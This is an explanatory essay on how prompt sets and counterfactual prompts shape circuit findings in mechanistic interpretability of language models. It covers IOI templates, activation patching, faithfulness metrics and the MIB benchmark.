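# Choosing Prompts for Interpretability Studies of Language Models

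## What the choice of prompts decides in a circuit study

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal parts. For language models, much of this work consists of circuit studies. Researchers choose a task the model can do, run the model on a set of input texts (the prompt set) that call for the task, alter internal parts, and record how the output changes. The parts that matter for the task form a circuit. Researchers then make a claim about the model, but all their measurements come from those particular prompts, and a different prompt set can yield a different circuit.

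Many prompt sets come from templates, which are sentence frames with slots for names, places and objects. The best-known example is indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated such sentences to work out how GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is tiny by today's standards, picks the right name.

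### Inside the model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To predict the next token, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to it.

Between input and output, the model keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this residual stream as a running total. It starts as the token's embedding, and each layer adds its output. Earlier layers pass results to later ones through the stream, which does no processing itself.

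The processing happens in attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention head moves information between positions. At the last token of the Mary sentence, for instance, a head can put most of its attention weight on "Mary" and copy information about that name to the end, where the model predicts the next token. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, twelve in each of twelve layers. An MLP layer works on each position separately, transforming the vector there and adding the result back. A component's activation is its output on a given prompt.

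Researchers treat the model as a graph, with components as nodes and connections as edges. A circuit is a subset of those components and connections that is claimed to carry out the task. The IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues contains 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name. The mechanism is this procedure for computing the answer, while the circuit is the part of the model where it happens. Two different circuits may implement the same mechanism or different ones.

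### One activation-patching experiment

Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its value from another prompt and measures the change in output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a general recipe. The example below applies it to the Mary sentence, using invented numbers.

1. Run the model on the original sentence and save the activations of its heads. Read off the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer ("Mary") minus the logit of a chosen wrong one ("John"). Say it is 3.0.
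2. Run the model on a counterfactual prompt, one that matches the original except in the feature under study: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The right answer is now "John". Keep subtracting in the same order, Mary minus John, and the result is -3.0.
3. Run the counterfactual again, but overwrite one head's activation at the last token with the value from the original run. Every later layer recomputes with the foreign value in place. The logit difference comes out at 1.5.

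Patching this head alone recovers 4.5 of the 6.0 difference between the two unpatched runs, or 75% of the original behaviour.

Part of the model predicts only that some name comes next, and it raises the logits for "Mary" and "John" alike. Subtracting one logit from the other cancels this effect. Heimersheim and Nanda trust this metric more than the alternatives, but they warn that the difference can also rise because the logit for "John" fell, so a patch that merely damages the model may look helpful.

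Researchers can also patch in the other direction, running the model on the original sentence and inserting the head's counterfactual activation to test whether the model depends on that head. The two tests can give different results. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the heads that normally copy the answer to the end of the sentence, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads did the copying instead.

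Repeating the experiment across the model gives each component or connection an attribution score, which measures how much it affects the output on a given prompt. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) counts some 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small. Patching each one on every prompt is slow, so many studies approximate the scores with gradients.

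### Faithfulness

The scores suggest a candidate circuit. To test it, researchers leave the circuit alone, patch everything outside it, and see how much of the full model's behaviour remains. This is faithfulness. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, and Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, compute it with the same formula:

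$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here m is the metric, normally the logit difference averaged over the prompt set. G is the full, unmodified model. C is the circuit, run on the original prompts while everything outside it takes replacement activations. The empty set is the model with every component replaced, and its score is the floor. If the full model scores 3.0, the floor is -3.0 and the circuit scores 1.5, then f is 4.5 divided by 6.0, or 0.75. This is the same calculation as for a single head, applied to a whole circuit.

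The result can go above 1 or below 0, even though it looks like a percentage. It exceeds 1 whenever the circuit does better than the full model, which happens easily if the circuit omits components that push towards the wrong answer, such as the attention heads Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. It drops below 0 when the circuit scores worse than the floor. Rai and colleagues got -0.17 when they ran a circuit for arithmetic on a task about which object is in which box.

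Some published values are far from 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), a study of sentences whose openings invite a misreading, reports 3.48 for one circuit and 0.07 for another. Its definition averages the per-prompt ratios, whereas *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) averages each term over the prompts and then divides. The two methods can give different results. In an invented example with two prompts and a floor of 0, the full model scores 4.0 and 0.5, and the circuit scores 3.6 and 1.0. Dividing the averages gives 1.02. Averaging the ratios gives 1.45, because it gives equal weight to the second prompt, on which the full model barely had a preference.

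Older figures need to be read with similar care. GPT-2 small has a mean logit difference of 3.56 on the IOI sentences, and the circuit found by Wang and colleagues comes within 0.46 of that, which is how they get 87%. This percentage equals f only if the floor is zero.

Other measures treat overshooting as an error. *Query Circuits* (2025), which looks for the circuit behind a single prompt, scores the distance from the full model in either direction and keeps the result between 0 and 1. A circuit with f of 1.5 gets the same score, 0.5, as one with f of 0.5. Mueller and colleagues compute f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and report two summaries, one that rewards high performance and one that penalises any departure from the full model.

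Even when f is exactly 1, other circuits may also produce the answer. If a model had two identical routes to the answer, either one alone would be faithful. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) therefore reports both faithfulness and a removal score, which measures the effect of patching the circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact.

### Where the prompts come in

Prompts enter this procedure in three places: they define the task, they supply the replacement activations, and the scores are averages over them.

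Indirect object identification (IOI) has no formal definition that a computer could check a circuit against. Researchers instead use a dataset and a way of scoring answers. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) defines a task as that pair, so changing either one changes the task. Three different figures for GPT-2 small are all reported as IOI results. The model prefers the right name to the wrong one on 99.3% of Wang and colleagues' sentences. It gets 92% on the benchmark of Mueller and colleagues, which has its own IOI sentences and lets the model generate freely. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts its accuracy at 79.7%.

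The replacement activations narrow the task further, since patching can only reveal components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching between a sentence about Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden, each ending "is the leader of", doesn't reveal the components that select a country as the kind of answer, because both prompts use them equally. Researchers often want this, because it excludes generic grammar. But it means that the task a circuit has to perform depends partly on how researchers test it, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) argue in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. For example, Mueller and colleagues note that if the counterfactual swaps a name for a random one, the task becomes choosing the indirect object over a random name, which is not the same as producing the indirect object. Conmy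 and colleagues tried three circuit-finding algorithms on circuits that earlier researchers had mapped and found the algorithms very sensitive to the choice of counterfactual prompts.

In the usual workflow, as Rai and colleagues describe it, researchers compute an attribution score for each connection on each prompt, average the scores over the prompt set, and keep the smallest group of top-ranked connections that reaches a target faithfulness, generally 80% or more. This procedure returns one circuit even if the model processes some prompts differently from others. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) states that a circuit faithful on a distribution of prompts is also faithful, within the same tolerance, on any subset of it. That is true if each prompt must meet the tolerance, but not if only the average must, since two prompts with faithfulness 1.6 and 0.4 average to a perfect 1.0.

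A circuit is always a circuit for some distribution of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda say that patching results in general cover only the prompts used to produce them. A small change can take a prompt outside the distribution studied. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence to the IOI prompts that mentions the indirect object a second time, such as "Mary had a good day", the mean logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. Some of the heads also attended to the extra mention. This pattern never occurs with the original template, and Wang and colleagues note that their analysis does not cover it.

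### Signal, noise and localisation

A measured effect usually mixes signal and noise. The signal is the part due to the computation under study, which for IOI is detecting the repeated name and choosing the other one. The noise is variation due to sampling, wording or unrelated computation.

*Attention Diagnostics* (Fields, 2026), a blog post on GPT-2 small, gives an example of the last kind. It compares 50 IOI prompts with 50 similar ones in which no name repeats and measures, without any patching, how sharply each head focuses its attention. Heads from the known circuit shifted more between the two sets than other heads did (p = 0.0002). A few heads outside the circuit also shifted, and Fields suspects that they respond to the syntax of these sentences rather than to the IOI computation. More prompts from the same template would reduce the variation from the choice of names, but they would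 not remove an effect like this.

Localisation is the degree to which the effect concentrates in a few components. The IOI circuit is highly localised, since it contains 1.1% of the heads when each head is counted separately at each token position. A small circuit is easier to understand, but localisation is not evidence of signal. A head that reacted only to the comma in a template would be perfectly localised and of no interest. A diffuse result is not necessarily noise either, because the model may spread the computation over many components.

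### Reusing a known set or choosing by a criterion

A researcher can start with a prompt set that others already understand, or choose prompts by a stated criterion, such as how well they represent ordinary text or how consistent their attribution scores are.

Using the familiar set of prompts has several advantages. A clearly defined behaviour gives a circuit that is easier to interpret than the mixture behind a vague one, and Conmy and colleagues consider it intractable for now to explain what a language model does on all its inputs. Wang and colleagues compare their narrow task to a model organism in biology, which is studied for lessons that apply beyond its own species. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* uses IOI because the answer is a single token, the wording varies in controlled ways, the model gets some prompts wrong, and there is a known circuit to compare with. Without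 a known circuit or something like it, anyone testing a new method cannot tell whether the method found the right heads.

Researchers who keep studying the same sentences may get better at explaining only those sentences. Mueller and colleagues raise this concern, so they took two of their benchmark's four tasks from well-studied ones and two from tasks that hardly anyone had studied. A stated criterion for choosing prompts makes the scope of a claim easier to see, but it takes effort, makes studies harder to compare, and can bias the result. If researchers keep the prompts that give tidy circuits, the circuit they report will be tidy partly because of how they chose the prompts.

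In practice the approaches overlap, because careful studies at least require that the model can do the task. GPT-2 small answers 6% of the benchmark's simple multiple-choice questions correctly, so there is little point in looking for its circuit for them. If the model can do the task, the right choice of prompts depends on the study's claim. The old template is probably enough to show that a new method recovers known heads, but showing how a model identifies indirect objects in English generally requires at least testing the circuit on other English text.

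## How the standard template prompts were made and why they are reused

Wang and colleagues say they chose indirect object identification (IOI) because the task is linguistically meaningful and a person can write down an algorithm that solves it. The algorithm picks whichever of the two names in the sentence isn't the subject of the last clause. In 2023 other groups chose tasks for similar reasons, and a few prompt sets from that period became standard for testing interpretability methods.

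### The fifteen IOI templates

All the original IOI sentences come from 15 templates. In the table below, B is the subject, whose name occurs twice, and A is the indirect object, whose name is the answer.

| Ending | Openings that lead into it |
|---|---|
| B gave a OBJECT to | Then, B and A went to the PLACE. / Then, B and A had a lot of fun at the PLACE. / After B and A went to the PLACE, / While B and A were working at the PLACE, / While B and A were commuting to the PLACE, / After the lunch, B and A went to the PLACE. / Afterwards, B and A went to the PLACE. |
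| B gave it to | The PLACE B and A went to had a OBJECT. / Friends B and A found a OBJECT. |
| B decided to give a OBJECT to | Then, B and A were working at the PLACE. |
| B wanted to give a OBJECT to | Then, B and A were thinking about going to the PLACE. |
| B decided to give it to; B decided to give the OBJECT to | When B and A got a OBJECT at the PLACE, (one template with each ending) |
| B said to | Then, B and A had a long argument, and afterwards / Then, B and A had a long argument. Afterwards |

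The usual example sentence, about Mary and John at the store, doesn't exactly match any of these templates. The nearest one opens with "After" instead of "When". Wang and colleagues describe the subject as giving an object in all their examples, but nobody gives anything in the two "said to" templates.

The names in the table run B, A, B, A, so researchers call this order BABA. Wang and colleagues also used the templates with the first two names swapped, which gives ABBA. Mixing the orders rules out a shortcut, because in BABA sentences the answer is always the second person mentioned, and a model given only those could be right every time without detecting which name repeats.

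The names come from a list of 100 English first names, and the places and objects from a hand-made list of 20 common words. Filling the templates from these lists yields many millions of distinct sentences but only a few sentence shapes. To knock out a head, Wang and colleagues replaced its activation with an average over similar sentences. This average is only meaningful if each token position has the same grammatical role in all of them, so they used single-token words and averaged within each template separately.

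On these sentences, GPT-2 small almost always gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. Across 100,000 examples, however, it gave the right name an average probability of only 49%.

The circuit follows the written algorithm fairly closely. Suppose John is the repeated name and Mary the answer. Three duplicate-token heads detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before. Four induction heads, which depend on two previous-token heads, detect the same thing by attending to the word after the first "John". Four S-inhibition heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where they steer three name-mover heads away from John, so that these attend to Mary and copy her name to the output. Two negative name-mover heads make the right answer less likely, and eight backup heads copy the name if the name movers are disabled. These add up to 26 heads, although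 Wang and colleagues count 28 in the abstract on the conference's website.

The S-inhibition heads could be passing on which name repeats or where that name first appears. Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching in these heads' outputs from altered sentences. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45 when the altered sentences had unrelated names in the same positions, and to -0.99 when they kept the same repeated name but swapped the first two names. The circuit therefore relies more on the name's position than on the name itself, though the written algorithm doesn't mention this.

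The analysis is also incomplete, because it covers only attention heads and the model can't do the task without the MLP layers after the first. When Wang and colleagues searched for groups of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently, they found effects that differed by up to 87% of the original logit difference. They acknowledge that the circuit fails their hardest tests, and later researchers have disputed how faithful it is.

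### Winograd sentences

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in one word or short phrase, and this difference decides whom a pronoun refers to. In "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't successful", "he" is Paul. If the last word is "available" instead, "he" is George. Grammar allows both readings, so the reader has to know that a caller can fail to get through and that the person called can be unavailable.

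In *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding*, Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues (2023) built 200 such pairs from two existing datasets to test whether models represent the situation a sentence describes, including facts it leaves unstated. They examined the internals of masked language models, which read a whole sentence and fill in a gap, whereas GPT-2 reads from left to right and predicts the next token. They replaced the pronoun with a gap and compared the probabilities of the two noun phrases there.

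Most of their analysis concerns the largest version of ALBERT, the best of the open models they tried. It got both sentences right in 31.5% of pairs, while people did so in 94.1%. On a weaker test, where the changed word only has to shift the model's preference in the right direction, it scored 81.5%, compared with 50% for chance.

In the patching experiment, each sentence in a pair serves as the counterfactual for the other, so no separate counterfactual has to be written. Yamakoshi and colleagues replaced the activation in one sentence with the activation from its partner, one layer and one token at a time. In early layers, doing this at the changed word switched the model's prediction. The effect there declined from about layer 9. Effects appeared at the gap from layer 6, at other words in the sentence from layer 7, and at the two noun phrases from layer 9. In the Paul and George sentence,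 the early effects outside the changed word were at "tried to call" and at a comma. Yamakoshi and colleagues conclude that information from the changed word first collects elsewhere in the sentence, then reaches the noun phrases, and finally guides the choice between them. Of the model's 64 heads, 23 had a significant effect in at least one layer and place.

To check that this wasn't just the route for any pronoun, Yamakoshi and colleagues built a version in which grammar alone determined the answer. It began "They tried to call George" and hid the final word, a pronoun, but left "weren't" or "wasn't" visible to show whether it was plural. In this version, the information took a more direct path from the verb to the hidden word. However, the routes overlapped, and the researchers call this part of their work highly exploratory.

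They also worried that ALBERT might rely on lexical shortcuts. If something "was tasty", a pie is a better guess than a boat, regardless of the rest of the sentence. In that case the 23 heads might belong to a circuit for word associations and have little to do with understanding a situation. An additional analysis led them to think this unlikely, but they leave open whether the model has a genuine representation of the situation. As a control, they also swapped a word for a synonym, such as "accessible" for "available", and found no significant effect. This rules out a response to just any change of word, but not word associations, since two synonyms would have much the same ones.

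### Years and docstrings

GPT-2 small is poor at mathematics, so Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, looked for a mathematical task it could do. They used prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any ending above 32 is valid. In the template, "war" can be replaced with other nouns from a list of 120 that name things with a duration. Because each prompt has many valid endings, they scored the model by adding up the probabilities of the valid endings and subtracting the probabilities of the others. The model scored 0.817 on a scale from -1 to 1.

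Hanna and colleagues found a circuit in which attention heads pass on the start year and four MLP layers raise the probability of later years. On its own, the circuit scored 0.727, about 89% of the full model's score. It also worked well on prompts saying that something started in one year and ended in another. But when they reversed the order, giving the end year and asking for the start year, the same circuit produced years that were too late.

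Heimersheim and Janiak (2023) chose the task for *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* by searching code for places where a small four-layer model predicted much better than a similar three-layer one. The clearest case was docstrings, the descriptions that programmers write inside Python functions. A docstring often lists the function's arguments in order, so if a function takes the arguments "load", "size", "files" and "last", the line after the one for "size" should describe "files". The four-layer model predicted the right argument about 75% of the time.

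### What the choices have in common

Researchers seldom list their criteria for choosing prompts, but the same ones recur in these studies. Each criterion makes the experiment easier but leaves something out.

A one-token answer can be scored from a single prediction, without anyone having to judge free text. But requiring one-token answers also limits what a study can cover, because the tokeniser determines which answers qualify. GPT-2's tokeniser tends to keep frequent strings whole and split rarer ones, so a list of one-token first names will favour common names. In the greater-than study, the same requirement excluded common cases instead. The tokeniser splits 1732 into "17" and "32" but keeps round centuries and twentieth-century years whole, so Hanna and colleagues excluded those years. The requirement can also exclude models, as when Mueller and colleagues left Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5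 out of their circuit tests on arithmetic because both split numbers into single digits.

Researchers want a task that the model can do so that they don't have to discard many prompts. The Winograd study's main layer-by-layer analysis kept only the pairs that ALBERT got right in both the original and the grammatical version, and the published statistics imply that this left 58 of the 200. An older model, BERT, got only 22 pairs fully right. Choosing a task with high accuracy avoids this loss, but it steers researchers towards easy tasks and away from the errors that a safety researcher might most want to explain.

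IOI prompts have an obvious wrong answer, the other name, whose logit can be subtracted from that of the right name. This logit difference doesn't show how the model knows that a name should come next. Heimersheim and Janiak likewise say that they study how the model picks the right argument, not how it knows to predict an argument. Their task had several possible wrong answers, so they compared the right argument with whichever wrong one had the highest logit.

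Template prompts can be made equal in length and aligned token by token, so researchers can patch the same position in all of them and average the results. Winograd sentences vary too much for this. Yamakoshi and colleagues had to sort their tokens into broad classes, including one called "rest" for everything except the changed word, the noun phrases, the gap and the verb after it. The strongest tokens in that class differed from sentence to sentence, so readers can't tell from the averages where the information went. Templates avoid this problem by leaving out most of the variety of ordinary sentences.

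When researchers can write down a simple algorithm for a task, they know what to look for and have names for the heads they find. But the model may use a different algorithm, or several at once. Heimersheim and Janiak listed three ways to solve the docstring task and were fairly certain that the model used at least two of them. To isolate one, they added extra arguments to the function so that the others would give the wrong answer. The model's accuracy dropped to 56% on the resulting prompt, which they call weird. The circuit they found is a reasonable account of one method on that prompt, but it recovers at most half of the model's performance.

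Together the criteria favour tasks like the IOI, Winograd and docstring prompts, where the answer is already in the text and the model has to select it. Attention heads are well suited to this because they move information between positions. The greater-than task is the exception, and MLP layers do the main computation in it. Researchers who drew conclusions only from selection tasks could overestimate the role of attention heads in language models generally.

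### Why the sets are reused

In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, Nanda described the circuit in the IOI paper as "maybe the third example of a well understood circuit in a real model". Mapping it by hand took a long chain of experiments. Other researchers could then test a new method by running it on the same sentences and checking whether it found the same heads, as Conmy and colleagues did with their automatic search.

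Software makes reuse even easier. *Docstring official*, a documentation page for a patching library, describes a function that returns the docstring circuit for replication. It also notes that Heimersheim and Janiak left some token positions unspecified, so the library's author included every position in the relevant range. The reference circuit is therefore partly a later reconstruction, and a method whose result differs from it at one of those positions isn't necessarily wrong.

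IOI is still in use in 2026. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* audits GPT-2 small on it, and Adhikari (2026), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trains very small models on the task to see how small a circuit it needs. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, uses it to demonstrate a five-stage method for analysing a model's internal features. The patching stage took about seven minutes on an ordinary processor to find the three name movers and one of the negative heads, which could be checked against the known circuit.

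A prompt set can shrink as it passes from one study to the next. Munigety's standard prompts use one sentence frame instead of 15, and 16 names instead of 100. The model answered every prompt correctly. Munigety says the task supplies "known mechanistic ground truth", a stronger claim than any Wang and colleagues made for their circuit, which fails some of their own tests. Munigety also calls head 7 in layer 10 a backup head, whereas Wang and colleagues classed it as a negative name mover.

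Well-known prompts cause another problem when the researcher is an AI system. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the IOI circuit, including name movers, S-inhibition heads and specific head numbers. The answer presents these as the heads reported in the literature and credits the work to Anthropic, although Wang and colleagues were mostly at Redwood Research. A model that can recall a published circuit, even with mistakes, may not need to discover it, so success on IOI is weak evidence that an AI agent can analyse an unfamiliar circuit.

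### A benchmark with fixed prompts

MIB, a 2025 benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, standardizes this informal reuse. It specifies the tasks, the prompts, the counterfactual for each prompt, the metrics and a starting set of four models: GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks include two well-studied ones, IOI and arithmetic, and two unfamiliar multiple-choice tasks.

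| Task | What the model has to do | Prompts | Highest and lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Name the indirect object | 40,000 | Qwen 99%, Llama 69% |
| Arithmetic | Add or subtract numbers of up to two digits | About 75,000 | Addition: Llama 95%, GPT-2 0% |
| Simple multiple choice | Pick the colour that the prompt has just stated | 260 | Gemma and Qwen 100%, GPT-2 6% |
| AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC) | Answer school science questions | About 7,500 | Easy part: Llama 93%, GPT-2 3% |

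The largest model does worst on IOI. These figures come from letting the models write freely, so Llama is probably marked wrong when it continues with another sensible word.

The benchmark's IOI set is broader than the original, with 43 templates, 166 names, 247 places and 319 objects. In a typical prompt, Nick and John have been at a car dealership together, and the model has to complete "Nick offered a nail to". Mueller and colleagues split the templates and words into four groups, for training, validation, public testing and private testing. Researchers submit their circuits to an online leaderboard, which scores them on the private prompts. A method that has only adapted to particular names or templates should therefore lose its advantage on those prompts.

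Template prompts are useful largely because they let researchers control what changes between prompts. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small did much worse after an extra sentence that mentioned the indirect object again. To check whether the added length was to blame, they tried the same sentence with the subject's name instead, and the logit difference rose slightly, to 3.64. The two versions differ only in a name, so the harm must come from repeating the indirect object. A comparison this clean would be hard to find in ordinary text.

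Shared prompts also let researchers build on each other's results. Mueller and colleagues point out that before MIB, groups often compared new methods with older ones using their own measures, which made it hard to tell whether anything had improved. Common prompts make the differences clear. MIB's distance score is 0 for a circuit that matches the full model at every size and about 0.7 for random circuits. Several methods score 0.03 or less on IOI in GPT-2 small.

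The same results also support the main objection, that methods may become good at a few sentence frames and little else. Exact patching of every connection has the best distance score on IOI in GPT-2 small, 0.02. On IOI in Qwen it scores 0.49, much worse than approximations that need much less compute. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this could be because they ran the slow exact method on fewer examples, but a researcher who had tested only IOI in GPT-2 small would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which method to use.

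Scores also depend on the task. One gradient-based method scores 0.01 on IOI in Llama and 0.37 on the harder science questions in the same model. The science questions may need a more complicated circuit, so the gap doesn't prove that anyone tuned the method to IOI. But a good IOI score is weak evidence of how the method will do on a more realistic task. A model may also handle different IOI templates in different ways, so a shared template set doesn't guarantee a single circuit.

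A fixed benchmark also determines what researchers compare each prompt with. For circuits on IOI, MIB replaces the second mention of the subject with a new name, so that Bob offers the nail instead of Nick, and neither Nick nor John is still the right answer. Mueller and colleagues keep this pairing constant because changing it would change the task. Researchers who adopt the benchmark also adopt its comparison prompts, even if their own question calls for a different contrast.

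## Building the comparison prompt

Patching locates only what differs between the original prompt and the counterfactual prompt, which many papers call the corrupted prompt. So researchers who start from the same sentence in the same model can report different attention heads because they changed different words.

### Three changes to a sentence about the Colosseum

Heimersheim and Nanda explain this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". The model's activations carry several pieces of information, including that the text is English, that it is about the Colosseum and that it concerns a location. Setting an activation to zero could remove any of these, whereas a counterfactual prompt changes one and keeps the others.

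| Original | Counterfactual | What patching can locate |
|---|---|---|
| The Colosseum is in | Il Colosseo è dentro | Where the model stores the language of the text |
| The Colosseum is in | The Louvre is in | Where it identifies the landmark and recalls the location |
| The Colosseum is in the city of | The Colosseum is in the country of | Where it selects which fact about the landmark to recall |

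The model may recall the location in the same way in Italian and English, in which case the Italian pair won't reveal the recall step. The Louvre pair can reveal that step, but not the components that keep the answer in English. Changing only "city" to "country" won't reveal the components that recognise the Colosseum, because they behave the same way in both runs.

The Italian pair also isolates language less well than the other two. "È dentro" means "is inside", and an Italian would more naturally write "si trova a", so the patching results might reflect the odd wording as well as the language.

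Miller and colleagues showed the effect of information shared between prompts in a tiny model that software had compiled from a short program, so they knew exactly how it worked. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is required to calculate the proportion. Positions are the same in every prompt, so replacing this activation with one from another prompt changes nothing and makes the connection seem dispensable, whereas setting it to zero destroys the information and makes the connection seem essential.

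Conmy and colleagues tested three circuit-finding algorithms that worked by swapping activations between prompts, but used the zero version as the right answer, and the algorithms did poorly. Miller and colleagues changed the right answer to match the swapping, made all three algorithms score connections instead of whole components, and got perfect results from each.

### Which heads each IOI contrast reveals

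For IOI, Heimersheim and Nanda start from the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". The names appear in the order John, Mary, John, and the answer is Mary. Their counterfactuals include the following.

| Names in the counterfactual | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| John, Mary, Mary | Which name repeats, where it first occurs, and the answer | The first sentence, and the fact that a name repeats |
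| Mary, John, Mary | Which name repeats, and the answer | The repeated name comes first |
| John, Mary, Alice | No name repeats any more | The first sentence |
| Alice, Bob, Charlie | Every name, and no name repeats | Everything except the names |

Heimersheim and Nanda say the change to "Mary, John, Mary" keeps the subject and indirect object the same, but in their example both change. The example does fit their claim that the pair traces the indirect object's name, not its position.

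In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) tested the first contrast in the table on 500 IOI prompts. They patched one head at a time from the original run into the counterfactual run and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean across heads. Using the logit difference, they detected three of the four S-inhibition heads, which steer attention away from the repeated name, and both negative name movers. They detected only one of the three name movers, which copy the answer, and neither of the two duplicate-token heads they were looking for. All the detected heads belong to the circuit that Wang and colleagues had mapped by hand, but a researcher using only this contrast would have missed much of that circuit.

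They then kept the final "John" and replaced the first two names with random ones, as in "Alice and Bob went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". This time they detected all three name movers, both negative name movers and no other heads.

The S-inhibition heads probably disappeared because of the direction of the patching. Inserting a head's original activations into the counterfactual run tests whether that head alone can bring the answer back. Heimersheim and Nanda compare the possibilities to AND and OR gates. If the answer needs both A and B, restoring A alone doesn't bring it back, although removing A from the original run hurts performance. If either is enough, restoring A works, but removing it has no effect because B still supplies the answer. In the "Alice and Bob" run, restoring an S-inhibition head can steer attention to the second name, but that name is now Bob, so there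 is no "Mary" to copy. A name mover's original output already contains "Mary", so restoring it can bring the answer back.

The pair "Mary, John, Mary" can also hide the role of the duplicate-token and induction heads, which detect the repeated name. When Wang and colleagues patched these heads using sentences with a different repeated name in the same place, the logit difference fell by less than 8% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. With sentences that changed where the repeated name first occurs, it fell by at least 88% as much. These heads pass on a position, so a pair that changes only the name makes them look almost useless.

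Replacing the repeated name with a third one, as in "John, Mary, Alice", is the right contrast for finding components that detect whether any name repeats. MIB uses a similar contrast for circuits. It can't reveal heads that only read the names in the first sentence, because those names are the same in both prompts.

Replacing all the names can reveal every class of head in the IOI circuit, but it doesn't distinguish their roles. Wang and colleagues used this contrast and identified the roles by patching a head's output only along chosen connections. They first looked for heads that affect the model's output directly, then for heads that affect where the name movers attend, and kept working backwards through the model. This contrast still doesn't reveal components that predict that some name comes next, because a name follows "gave a bottle of milk to" whichever names the prompt uses.

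Heimersheim and Nanda recommend making small changes to the prompt when exploring, since these show what each component tracks. To confirm a circuit, they recommend replacing everything outside it with activations from prompts that vary every feature the circuit supposedly uses. If the model still gives the right answer, the circuit probably isn't missing anything important for that set of prompts.

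### Replacing words or adding noise

All the contrasts so far replace words with other words. A researcher can also add random numbers from a Gaussian distribution to the embeddings of the key words, which avoids the need to write a second prompt. Meng and colleagues used this method in 2022 to study how models recall facts, and Zhang and Nanda compared it with word replacement on five tasks.

The factual recall tests in GPT-2 XL used 145 pairs such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". With noise, the effect of restoring groups of neighbouring MLP layers peaked clearly around layer 16. The peak was two to five times as high as with word replacement, where it hardly stood out. But noise doesn't always exaggerate localisation. For addition and subtraction in GPT-J, word replacement gave a peak up to four times as sharp as noise did, and for multiplication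 the two methods gave nearly the same results.

On the greater-than task, word replacement and noise picked out mostly different heads. The heads found with word replacement largely matched those in earlier work, while the heads found with noise mostly did not.

Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise gives the model an input unlike anything in its training. On normal IOI sentences, the name movers put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. After word replacement, they attended to the new correct name in the same way, but after noise they split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered the full logit difference after word replacement but only about half of it after noise. One duplicate-token head that normally helps also appeared harmful under noise.

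They called this evidence tentative and tested only models of up to six billion parameters and only one direction of patching. They advised replacing words where possible and using noise when no suitable word of the same length exists. In 2024, Heimersheim and Nanda wrote that researchers had mostly stopped using noise, partly because the result depends heavily on how much noise is added. With slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, a model can still recover the right answer.

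Noise is still in use, however. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) replaces the embeddings of a trigger sequence that makes a model switch from English to French with controlled noise. Unlike "Colosseum", which can be replaced with "Louvre", a trigger like this may have no natural substitute.

### A later test of replacement values

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two ways replacing an activation can harm a model's performance. It can delete information the model needs, which is the effect the researcher wants to measure. It can also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. The model may then treat the prompt as a different one, or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

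To reduce spoofing, they train a constant replacement value that does the least possible damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\mathcal{L}\big(M_A(x,a),\, M(x)\big)\right]$$

Here M(x) is the full model's output on prompt x, M_A(x, a) is its output when component A takes the value a, L measures how far apart these two outputs are, and D is the set of prompts. Like the constant, a zero, a mean or an activation from a random prompt contains no information about the particular prompt, so any harm these three cause beyond what the constant causes must come from spoofing.

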